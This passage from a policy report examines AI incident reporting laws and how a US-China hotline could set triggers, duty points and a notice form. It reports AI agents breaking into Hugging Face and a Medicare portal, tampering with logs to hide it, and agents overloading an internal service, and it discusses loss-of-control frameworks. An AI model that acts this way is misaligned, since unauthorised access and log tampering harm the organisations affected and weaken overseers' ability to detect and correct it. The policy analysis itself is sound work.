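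The total is also much larger than six. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. In September it promised to publish incidents within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. This improves on the Medicare case, though the company still decides when an incident is ready.

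### What developers must report

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report such incidents. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass a law that would include incident reporting. Until Congress acts, reporting duties come from state laws.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report can be short, giving the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty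 of up to $1 million.

Very few events qualify, because the law covers only these:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. The threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
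- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the clause on deception could have applied. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes it as unclear whether the attack met every part of that clause. The agents may only have been using every available means to solve their task, and it is hard to show that a break-in with limited losses raised the risk of mass death.

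California agreed that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The METR investigators reported two weeks later that agents had tried to tamper with logs. This strengthens the argument for deception, but the finding came long after a 15-day deadline would have passed. Arnold and Llerena mainly complain that officials need the facts to decide whether an incident qualifies, while reports are meant to supply those facts.

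New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office within the state's financial regulator, compared with 15 days in California. The RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois define an incident the same way California does, so the shorter deadline would not have required developers to report any of the 2026 cases that the definition leaves out.

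*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill. OpenAI now wants a stronger law too. It proposed in August that developers be required to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A monitoring duty could help developers discover incidents sooner, which a reporting deadline cannot do. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

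The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering such events. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, calls for a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough.

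Under a broad reading of the EU's AI Act, OpenAI would have had to send the EU a first report on the Hugging Face incident by 25 July and one on the Medicare breach by about 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. A narrower reading could exclude both incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. The Medicare breach may also have been too minor to count as serious. The Act separately requires makers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents within two to 15 days, but the EU has postponed the rules on those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

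### What the victims must report

Other laws put the duty to report on the organisation whose systems fail. They require faster reporting than the laws for developers, partly because a bank, for example, knows at once that its payments have stopped.

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in important sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing that rule. The act also may not cover accidents, because it defines an incident as something that endangers a system "without lawful authority". For example, it might not apply if AI agents that each had permission to use a payment service flooded it with requests.

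American banks have been under a stricter and more useful rule since 2022, which gives them 36 hours to tell their federal regulator about a computer-security incident that seriously disrupts their services. The rule depends on actual harm to a system, including its availability, so a bank has to report even an accidental overload. It does not cover the hospitals in the opening scene.

China's rules set the shortest deadlines. Under measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report any incident above the lowest of four severity grades within one hour, to both their sector's regulator and the police. Most other network operators have four hours to report to the provincial cyberspace authority. For the two highest grades, the sector regulator must inform the national authorities within half an hour. Incidents include software faults as well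 as attacks, and an operator that doesn't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first. An operator that took reasonable precautions and reported properly may receive a lighter penalty or none.

American developers have less reassurance. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents, and OpenAI complained that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state may well be right about OpenAI's precautions, but other companies will have noticed that OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures and then had to defend itself in court. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that,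 under voluntary reporting, more open companies face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

### Whether a report can cross a border

The table compares the rules and applies them to the two cases with reasonably complete dates.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Route to a foreign government | Hugging Face or Medicare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer to the state emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Through Washington | Neither |
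| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer to an office in the financial regulator | 72 hours | Through Washington | Neither |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Yes, with a confidentiality arrangement | Possibly both |
| US critical-infrastructure act | Victim to CISA | 72 hours, once the rule is in effect | None set out in the act | Probably neither |
| US bank rule | Bank to its federal regulator | 36 hours | Yes, to foreign bank supervisors | Neither |
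| China's incident measures | Network operator in China to regulators and police | 1 to 4 hours | None set out in the measures | Neither |

California may pass a developer's report to its legislature and governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Foreign governments are not on the list, and the state must first "strongly consider" trade secrets and national security. A notice to Beijing would therefore go from a company to a state emergency office, then to a federal agency if the state chooses to forward it, then to the Treasury officials who lead the AI dialogue. Under the Chinese measures, a report goes quickly up to the cyberspace authorities and the police, who would still have to tell China's trade officials in that dialogue.

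The EU has the clearest arrangement. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for European reports to help the United States. The EU could in principle sign a similar agreement with China, though companies would object strongly.

Governments can still warn each other despite the lack of an express route. The United States can tell China that an American system is causing trouble without handing over the company's report, and a first notice needs very little of what the company would consider secret. But officials who receive a confidential report will ask a lawyer before they repeat any of it abroad, and during an outage the legal review could take longer than the outage itself. It would help if each government decided in advance which few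 facts its officials may always pass on, such as the time, the systems affected and whether the activity has stopped.

### When no developer knows it is involved

All three laws for developers assume that a company can recognise an incident as its own, but perhaps no company can do so in an emergent agent outage. Suppose that the 900 requests a second reaching the bank in the opening example come equally from the agents of 100 firms, nine from each. When the load triples to 2,700, each firm's agents send 27, and the firm can see from its logs only that a bank abroad has stopped answering. It has no reason to think that it is causing a problem or to call a government.

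California's definition would probably exclude the outage even if people died and the damage passed $1 billion. Agents that repeat a request have not helped anyone build a weapon or evaded their users' control, and it would be a stretch to call the repeats a cyberattack. The law also excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. Each developer could correctly argue that its own share of the traffic made no difference, even though the combined traffic brought the service down. The European code has a similar weakness, since its reporting deadline starts to run only when a developer learns that its model was involved.

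OpenAI had a small outage of this general kind on 4 July, when sustained activity by its own agents made the internal software service unavailable. Unlike in the bank's case, the agents had also broken into the service. Although OpenAI owned the agents, the service and all the logs, its senior responders missed the significance of the communication between the agents. Investigators of a payment failure would have to find similar connections across dozens of firms and several countries.

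Organisations that serve many of the firms at once are the most likely to see the pattern. A cloud provider might notice that hundreds of customers are sending more traffic to one bank, and a model developer might notice that its customers' agents are stuck on the same step. The developer would not see the activity of firms that run freely downloadable models on their own machines. None of the rules in the table requires a provider to look for such a pattern among its customers. A general duty to do so would produce many false alarms and give governments a reason to monitor ordinary business traffic.

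A narrower power would do less damage. Once a victim has reported a serious outage, a government could ask all the main cloud and AI companies the same question, such as whether their customers' agents have sent unusual traffic to a given address since nine that morning. The companies would have a few hours to answer, and the law would not treat confirming some such traffic as an admission of fault. Arnold and Llerena recommend investigative powers for officials and a simple first notice followed by a fuller report, though they had incidents at a single developer in mind. Australia, which is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, could include such a power from the start.

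In an emergent outage, the country whose agents send most of the traffic would often first hear of the problem from the victim's government. Its officials would need the bank's address and the time of the first failure to know what to ask their own companies.

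## Deciding which incidents must be notified

Once officials have the facts from a company, they need a rule, called the agreement's trigger, for deciding whether to pass them on to the rival government. The United States and China have not published one, and Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports no definition of the "serious incidents" in Bessent's November speech. Christopher LaRoche complained that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, according to EconoTimes.

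Officials have to apply a notification trigger early, before they have all the facts. In the opening scene, the cabinet meets a week before the engineers' findings are ready, so a trigger that depended on those findings would be useless.

### Cause, effect, target and appearance

The most natural trigger for notification is the cause of an event, such as loss of control over an AI system, deliberate misuse or an accident. The cause determines the right response. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidental loss of control, for example when agents interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, when an AI system intentionally undermines its human controllers. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the trading halts on stock exchanges, because cutting the link between the systems stops the problem.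 An adversarial system would adapt to such measures, so he recommends planned escalation against it.

But his framework does not cover how incidents are detected and verified, and a trigger has to work at that stage. If the agreement requires notice of a "loss of control", the official on duty must first know that control has been lost. No official could have known this from the logs of the payment failure, so a cautious one would wait for the engineers and could truthfully say that the agreement did not yet require a notice.

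More facts may not settle whether an incident must be notified, because experts define the causes differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions of loss of control. Even the two with the broadest support, in the International AI Safety Report and the European code of practice, differ on which outcomes count and how soon to expect them. Human and machine errors can also be hard to separate. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes how the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. It lists several causes, including a misidentification by the ship's Aegis combat system, an aggressive commander, and the captain of a nearby ship, who correctly thought the plane was civilian but trusted the machine over his own judgement. If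 an agreement had required notification of "AI accidents", officials in Washington would have argued about whether the shootdown qualified.

A trigger based on effects avoids these arguments. Officials can count deaths, closed hospitals or failed payments without knowing what caused them. The European Union's rules for IT failures at financial firms use such measures, including more than 100,000 affected clients, an interruption of over 24 hours, and disruption in at least two member states. But this trigger works only after somebody has been harmed, and officials then need time to add up the harm. The 24-hour measure would be far too slow for the cabinet in the opening scene. Officials also cannot tell an AI incident from a flood or a cut cable by its effects alone.

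The target is usually quicker to establish. Hospital staff know within minutes that their records are unavailable, and the agreement can list hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems. A list suits nuclear command particularly well, since even a minor intrusion there is dangerous. It is less reliable for civilian services, because it might include Australia's Medicare portal, where the harm was slight, but omit an obscure payment interface that half the country's shops depend on. Each government may also be reluctant to give its rival a list of the systems it most fears losing.

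The last option is to base the decision on how the event looks to the other side. This comes closest to the purpose of the agreement. It covers the near-boarding of the Chinese cargo ship, in which nobody was hurt and no network failed. It also covers a government's own emergency measures. Gruetzemacher's plans for severe accidents include dividing up a national network and taking emergency control of computing power, which could alarm a rival. But an official who knows the event was an accident may struggle to imagine why anyone would suspect otherwise.

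### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union also had to cover events whose cause might at first be unknown. Article 2 requires immediate notice of an accidental or unauthorised incident "or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" means that an incident must be notified even when its cause is unknown, so a government cannot justify a delay by saying that it is still investigating.

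Article 3 requires immediate notice when missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems or related communications, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. A government must therefore give notice even if it hasn't proved interference or identified who is responsible. The drafters could require so little evidence because the article covers a narrow set of incidents. An AI agreement could adopt this article with few changes and require notice of any sign that an AI agent has entered a nuclear command or warning system.

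The 1971 agreement also has a weaker provision, Article 5, for other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each government must try to avoid misinterpretation, and may inform the other or ask it for information when it thinks this is warranted. One government can therefore ask whether the other is responsible for an incident, but the agreement doesn't require a reply.

The 1971 agreement is a poor model for ordinary software for two reasons. Possible nuclear detonations are extremely rare, but unexplained computer failures happen every day, so a requirement to report "unexplained" incidents would produce far too many notices without further conditions. The agreement's main condition, a possible risk of nuclear war, also leaves each government to judge the danger for itself.

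### Four questions from the health rules

The World Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, which set rules for reporting outbreaks, give governments a more practical model. An outbreak, like a network failure, may cross borders before anyone knows what it is. The current text has applied since 19 September 2025, according to WHO.

The test starts with a short list. According to the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, the flowchart that accompanies the regulations, a government must always report smallpox, polio from wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause, it answers four questions:

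1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. The regulations break each question into smaller ones with examples. An event can count as serious even if there are few or no human cases so far, and it counts as unusual if its source is unknown. The fourth question concerns the reactions of other countries, and one of its sub-questions is whether foreign officials or the international media have already asked for more information.

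Under the rules, a government that lacks the information to answer the questions should still keep WHO advised and consult it. If WHO hears of an event from someone else and asks about it, the government must send at least an initial reply or an acknowledgement within 24 hours. Governments should also report, as far as practicable, evidence of risks they find outside their own territory. A similar rule would be useful for an AI agent that belongs to neither the United States nor China.

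The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* describes how the UK applies the test. For a listed disease, the office responsible for these notices gets the health ministry's approval and notifies WHO within 24 hours of confirmation. It may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before it has a laboratory result. For other events, officials and disease experts first judge the likely international impact.

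The health deadline is less strict than it sounds because it starts only after the assessment. The regulations require countries to be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours, so a government could take three days in total and still be on time. Three days may be tolerable for a disease that spreads through travellers, but the payment failure spread across a country in a morning. A government could also put off the assessment. In the Medicare case, the Australian agency assessed the incident promptly but rated its impact as low, so a 24-hour deadline would have made no difference because nobody would have thought it applied.

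An AI agreement would also lack a neutral recipient. A health ministry reports to an international organisation with its own doctors, while a US notice about an AI incident would go directly to a competitor. Governments might therefore interpret the same four questions much more narrowly.

### Triggers proposed for AI

The proposals made in 2026 combine cause, effect, target and appearance in different ways, and several would not cover the payment failure. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An advantage of this trigger is that investigators can often establish unauthorised access before they know anyone's intentions. It would have required notice of an intrusion like the one at Medicare as soon as the developer told its government.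 But it could miss an emergent agent outage, because every agent may have permission to use the service it helps to overload.

Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that do major physical or economic damage. His example was a hospital that has to close because AI has attacked its network by accident. The payment failure would probably cause enough harm to qualify, but Chan's example also presupposes findings that AI was responsible and that the attack was accidental. An agreement that required both findings would have the same defect as a trigger based on cause.

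His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. The agents in the payment failure were doing routine office work, so the event fits neither category. Sisson added that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. Her advice on whom to tell is useful, and it would cover the payment failure if the two governments agreed that payment systems are similarly critical.

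The Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天 calls for shared risk grades, reporting deadlines and consequences for failing to report. It also gives a reason for notices that the American experts did not mention. Notices create a record of cases, and without that record nobody can learn how the risks are changing. This is a good argument for reporting minor incidents, at least eventually. But the proposed consequences could keep minor incidents out of an agreement, because a government that faces a penalty for every missed notice will negotiate to require notice of as few incidents as possible.

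The proposal that best matches the opening scene came before the September summit. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which cites Reuters, Bessent and He Lifeng's teams proposed a notification system for national security threats. It could include warnings about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world, and notice when an autonomous system had done something the other side could mistake for an attack. Neither idea appears in the two texts published after the summit. Bessent later described a system that is narrower on both points, with each country reporting incidents involving its own models.

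Researchers had raised the problem of defining an incident well before these talks. Shoker and colleagues described a 2023 workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants recommended hotlines and incident sharing, but could not settle which model behaviours and misuses would qualify as incidents. They suggested separating new and dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. Reports of new capabilities fit better in the exchanges on model testing that Bessent also proposed than in an emergency channel, because nothing has happened yet.

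The most thorough attempt to test a trigger on actual cases is by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and applied them to ten incidents. Five called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no response. Three of their design choices would help an AI incident channel:

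- A few events require escalation before anyone is harmed, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its model. The criteria take this from the health rules' list of diseases.
- Small incidents with the same root cause count as one. A bank, an airline and a clinic might each report a minor failure, although together they are having a national outage.
- A near miss can justify an alert if it reveals a weakness that other systems or countries share.

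Under the framework's first criterion, an incident qualifies only if AI was a cause. The criterion allows for degrees of confidence, but an emergent outage could still fail it in the first hours, when it looks like any other overload. The framework also follows the exclusions in existing regulation, so it excluded a case of military AI targeting. For the same reason, it would probably exclude the cargo ship incident, which may have brought American and Chinese forces closer to a clash than any other AI error of 2026.

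### An illustrative test on four events

The test below adapts the health rules to AI. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It applies to any event in which an AI system is involved or officials cannot rule this out. Signs that an AI agent has entered or disturbed a nuclear command or missile warning system always require immediate notice, and the message goes straight to both leaders, as Sisson suggested. For everything else, officials answer four questions:

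1. Is the event causing serious harm, or about to?
2. Is it unexplained, or did an AI system do something its operator did not intend?
3. Has it affected the other country, or could it soon?
4. Could either government take the event, or the response to it, for a hostile act by the other?

The table applies these questions to three incidents of 2026 and to an invented cloud outage. In the outage, an engineer's mistake in a routine update takes banks and shops in several countries offline for six hours, and the provider announces the cause within the first hour. The Hugging Face row covers the United States and China as of 16 July, when the company had announced the break-in but nobody had yet traced it to OpenAI. The Medicare row covers the United States and Australia, treated here as rivals. In the third incident, in October, investigators reported that agents linked to the Chinese company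 Tencent were seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" by some agents but found no deliberate targeting, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

| Event | Serious harm? | Unexplained or unintended? | Affects the other country? | Could look hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, on 16 July | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
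| Medicare portal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent-linked agents | No | Yes | Yes, if the app was American | Doubtful |
| Ordinary cloud outage | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The health rule requires a notice when any two answers are positive, which works badly for AI incidents. The cloud outage would qualify even though everyone already knows what happened, and a few agents browsing a map app could qualify too. Almost any unintended action by an agent on a foreign website would require a notice.

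A better rule is to require notice only when the answer is yes to the question about hostile appearance and to at least one other question. The cloud outage then needs no notice, and the Tencent case becomes a matter for voluntary consultation. The Medicare case still qualifies, because an unknown agent inside a government health portal looks like espionage. The Hugging Face case also qualifies as of 16 July, when American officials could reasonably have suspected a foreign government. At that point Washington should have sent Beijing a question, since it had nothing to admit. Five days later OpenAI announced its role, and the incident no longer looked hostile. Officials therefore need to repeat the test as they learn more.

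The revised rule also covers the cargo ship incident, because three of the four answers are yes even though nobody was harmed. In the payment failure, all four answers are yes by noon, and nobody needs to know the cause to answer the questions.

This version depends heavily on a subjective question, so an official who wants to avoid sending a notice can decide that no reasonable government would be alarmed. The sub-question about foreign officials in the health rules points to a remedy. If the other government has already asked about an event, the answer to the question about appearance should automatically be yes. Either side could then demand explanations for trivial events, but the burden would be small if an acknowledgement sufficed as a first reply. Both governments would also have the same power to ask, which should suit Beijing's insistence on reciprocity.

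The agreement also needs a separate rule to limit delay. It could give officials two hours to answer the four questions, starting when the first government office receives a report rather than when somebody finishes an assessment. If they still could not answer, they would have to treat the event as unexplained and as one that could look hostile, which together require a notice. The governments could also keep their written answers and compare them at regular reviews, as the American and Soviet navies did with their accounts of incidents at sea.

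### The costs of a low and a high threshold

A low threshold for notification catches more of the dangerous incidents but mixes them with many harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that five incidents a year could cause a crisis. A low threshold catches all five and produces 500 notices, so one notice in 100 concerns a potential crisis. A higher threshold catches four of the five and produces 20 notices, so one in five does. An officer who receives 500 notices may well be slow to act on the important ones, in which case the lower threshold has gained little. But the incident that the higher threshold misses could be the worst of the year.

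The number of notices could realistically become a problem. If each of OpenAI's reports to more than 100 organisations had led to a notice, spread evenly over a year, one company would have caused about two a week. Participants in the 2023 workshop also warned that too much information creates risks even when it is accurate.

Every notice also exposes a weakness, which is sometimes politically damaging. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, reports that growing technology outages in the United States led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. Officials who have seen a colleague lose his job over outages will be reluctant to report minor ones to Beijing. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. It would help a little to adopt the European code's clause that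 reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits this principle with encouraging companies to share information quickly.

A high threshold avoids most of this but can leave the hotline unused during a real crisis. California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would have excluded the cargo ship and all three incidents in the table. It would also make silence harder to interpret. If Washington suffered an outage and heard nothing from Beijing, China might not be involved, China might be attacking, or a Chinese system might have caused $900 million in damage, which is below the threshold.

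The two governments could use more than one threshold. They could reserve immediate notice for events that might look hostile, consult voluntarily about doubtful ones, and list minor ones at their regular meetings. The list would provide the record of cases called for in the Chinese commentary without requiring immediate notice of minor incidents.

Gomez and colleagues suggest how to use such a list. They point out that if a harm is continuous and worldwide, a trigger based on its presence is always active and soon becomes meaningless. Banks have the same problem with fraud, so they measure the normal level of losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Washington and Beijing could do this for unauthorised access by AI agents. A rise from five cases a month to 50 would then require a notice, even if none of the 50 was serious.

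## Writing the message and staffing the line

Once a government decides to send a notice, someone has to write it, and someone in the other capital has to be on duty to read it and free to reply. The September 2026 texts do not assign either job. Stephen Wu, the investor who asked what counts as an incident, also wanted to know "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times.

### Choosing the duty points

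A duty point is the office that sends and receives notices for a government at any hour. Several kinds of office could do this for AI incidents, but each lacks something the job needs. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Office | Speed | Technical skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' offices | Fast once the leader is involved, slow before that | Low | Complete |
| Defence ministries | Command centres work day and night | Good on weapons, weaker on companies' software | Over armed forces only |
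| Treasury and trade officials | Office hours and personal contacts | Low | Direct access to the leaders |
| Cyber emergency teams | Watch desks work day and night | High on networks | Little beyond technical advice |
| Government AI institutes | Office hours | High on models | Very little |

Economic officials hold the job for now, largely by default, because Bessent and He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue. Both men can get a decision from their leaders quickly. But according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on remote access to AI chips. If the Treasury asks Beijing which Chinese agents are sending traffic to an American bank, Chinese officials may wonder whether their answer will be used to write the next rule.

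Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University favours a separate hotline between the militaries. In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times, he describes how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity. The other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Officers would need a direct link in that case because they control the systems on both sides. In a payment failure, however, a call from a defence ministry could itself cause alarm.

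The cyber emergency teams look like the best place for the duty point. These government engineers help organisations under attack, and their watch desks already receive reports from victims. But they lack the authority to give some assurances, such as promising Beijing that no American unit is attacking it. Each government could solve part of this problem by authorising the duty officer in advance to send a short first notice, containing only standard entries, without further approval. Anything more would need approval from a named official on call.

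The United States and Russia agreed on a similar division of work for cyber incidents in 2013. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical signs of malicious activity, and a telephone line would connect senior security officials in the White House and the Kremlin. Formal notices and questions would go through the two countries' permanently staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

The two duty points need not belong to the same kind of ministry. War on the Rocks notes that the American center is in the State Department, while the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. That precedent may be useful because, according to The Straits Times, China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while several agencies share responsibility in Washington. If China chose diplomats and the United States chose cyber engineers, a diplomat would receive a message full of network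 addresses. The diplomat could forward it, as long as the rules name a technical contact for each duty point.

### What Chernobyl changed

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the staff at first suspected their own reactor. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials said they knew of none. The Soviet news agency TASS published a few sentences about the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

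Governments adopted a treaty on such warnings five months after the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) applies when a release of radioactive material could cross a border and affect safety in another country. China signed it the day it was adopted.

Under the convention, the country where an accident happens must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, and the agency, what kind of accident it is, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly supply more details, including the facility involved, the cause, the characteristics of the release, weather and water conditions that could carry it abroad, measurements, protective measures and a forecast. It must add to this information at appropriate intervals until the emergency ends.

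Some of the wording would be valuable in an AI agreement. The country has to supply only the data "as then available", so it cannot use an unfinished investigation as an excuse for silence. It gives the "assumed or established cause", so officials can send a working theory and correct it later. It also reports protective measures that it has planned but not yet taken. The duty covers facilities owned by private persons and companies under the country's jurisdiction, so a government could not stay silent because a reactor was privately owned.

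The convention is less helpful on when to notify and on answering questions. It requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and each government judges for itself whether a release matters for safety in other countries. The duty to answer questions binds only a country that is already supplying information, and only as far as is reasonably practicable. Sweden would have gained little from that article, because it had received nothing when it asked its question.

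### A form for an AI incident

The convention's list converts fairly easily into a one-page form, as illustrated below. The last column shows what Washington could have sent about the Medicare portal on 12 August if Australia had been a rival. OpenAI had documented the incident by that date.

| Box | Nearest item in the 1986 convention | What the sender enters | Medicare example |
|---|---|---|---|
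| 1. Kind of message | None | Our system, our failure, or a question to you; real event or exercise | Our system; real |
| 2. Time | Time of the accident | First known effect, discovery and sending, all in universal time | Entry on 18 June, discovery by 12 August |
| 3. Systems affected | Exact location | Service, owner and network address | Statistics portal run by Services Australia |
| 4. Source | Facility or activity involved | Kind of AI system, and the operator's name if officials may release it | Research agent of an American developer |
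| 5. Known and unknown | Assumed or established cause | Separate lists, with the sender's confidence in each item | Known: it opened non-public files. Unknown: whether other agents did so |
| 6. How to recognise it | Characteristics of the release | Addresses, times and patterns of traffic | The way in that the agent found |
| 7. Steps taken or planned | Protective measures | What the sender has stopped, cut off or put on alert | Search of the developer's records |
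| 8. Request | None | What the receiver should do or answer | Close the way in and keep the logs |
| 9. Next message | Supplements at appropriate intervals | A fixed time, even if there may be nothing new | In 24 hours |

The time box can cause confusion because the Medicare breach has a different date in each country. Two teams that search their logs for different dates may conclude they are looking at different events.

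The sender could tick one of a few standard entries for the cause before adding any detail. Jiang suggests that a government should be able to describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last entry is useful because an official can truthfully choose it in the first hour. The form would also need an entry for an emergent agent outage, such as "several systems, no single source". Without it, an officer would have to name one system and might pick whichever appeared most often in the logs.

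Intelligence agencies and companies will object most to the box on how to recognise the activity. A list of addresses can show the receiver how well the sender monitors its networks, and a description of an agent's method can teach others to repeat it. But without these details, the receiver cannot block the right traffic and may block far too much. A reasonable minimum is the address under load, the hours involved and one pattern the receiver can search for. Officials can send the rest later through the technical teams.

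The box on steps taken may do the most to prevent a crisis, because the sender can use it to explain severed links and cyber alerts before the rival has to guess why they happened. It should include steps the cabinet is still considering, because a warning that arrives after the links go down is much less useful. This does limit the sender's freedom, because if the cabinet later decides to retaliate, it will have told the rival which preparations to watch for.

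### Sending the facts in stages

A first notice is a short message that the sender transmits before it knows the cause. For an AI incident, it would need only the kind of message, the time, the systems affected, the steps taken and the time of the next message. An officer could complete it in ten minutes. Later notices would fill in the remaining boxes and mark every changed entry. A final notice would close the case, because otherwise the receiver could not tell whether the sender had solved the problem or just stopped writing.

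The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have used fixed formats for decades. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, a notice of a long-range missile launch goes out at least 24 hours ahead and gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should come down. The officer who receives it already knows what each entry means and doesn't have to consider whether the tone is a signal.

Formats also make it easier to send bad news. A ministry drafting a letter to a rival will argue about tone, and its lawyers will ask for more time. If both governments have already approved the words "our system, unintended, activity continuing", the officer sending the message only has to decide whether they are true.

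Software failures vary more than missile launches, so AI incidents will not always fit the boxes on a notification form. A wrongly ticked box may look more certain than a hesitant sentence would. The form therefore needs a short space for plain text, and it must accept "unknown" as a complete answer in every box. The rules should also state that corrections are normal, because the first notice of a complicated failure will often be wrong.

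Replies can use the same format. The receiver would choose between "ours", "partly ours", "no trace found so far" and "still checking", and give a time for the next message. The form should not offer a plain "no" in the first hours, because a government can rarely search every company's records that fast.

### Checking who sent it

Voice and video offer some protection against impostors, but less than they used to. Erin Dumbacher's Foreign Affairs analysis, as summarised by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, cites a fake video from 2022 in which President Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. A year later, a fake broadcast had Vladimir Putin announce full mobilisation. Dumbacher warns that a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy is about to strike first. An impostor could also imitate a minister's voice in a call to a duty officer and withdraw a genuine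 warning.

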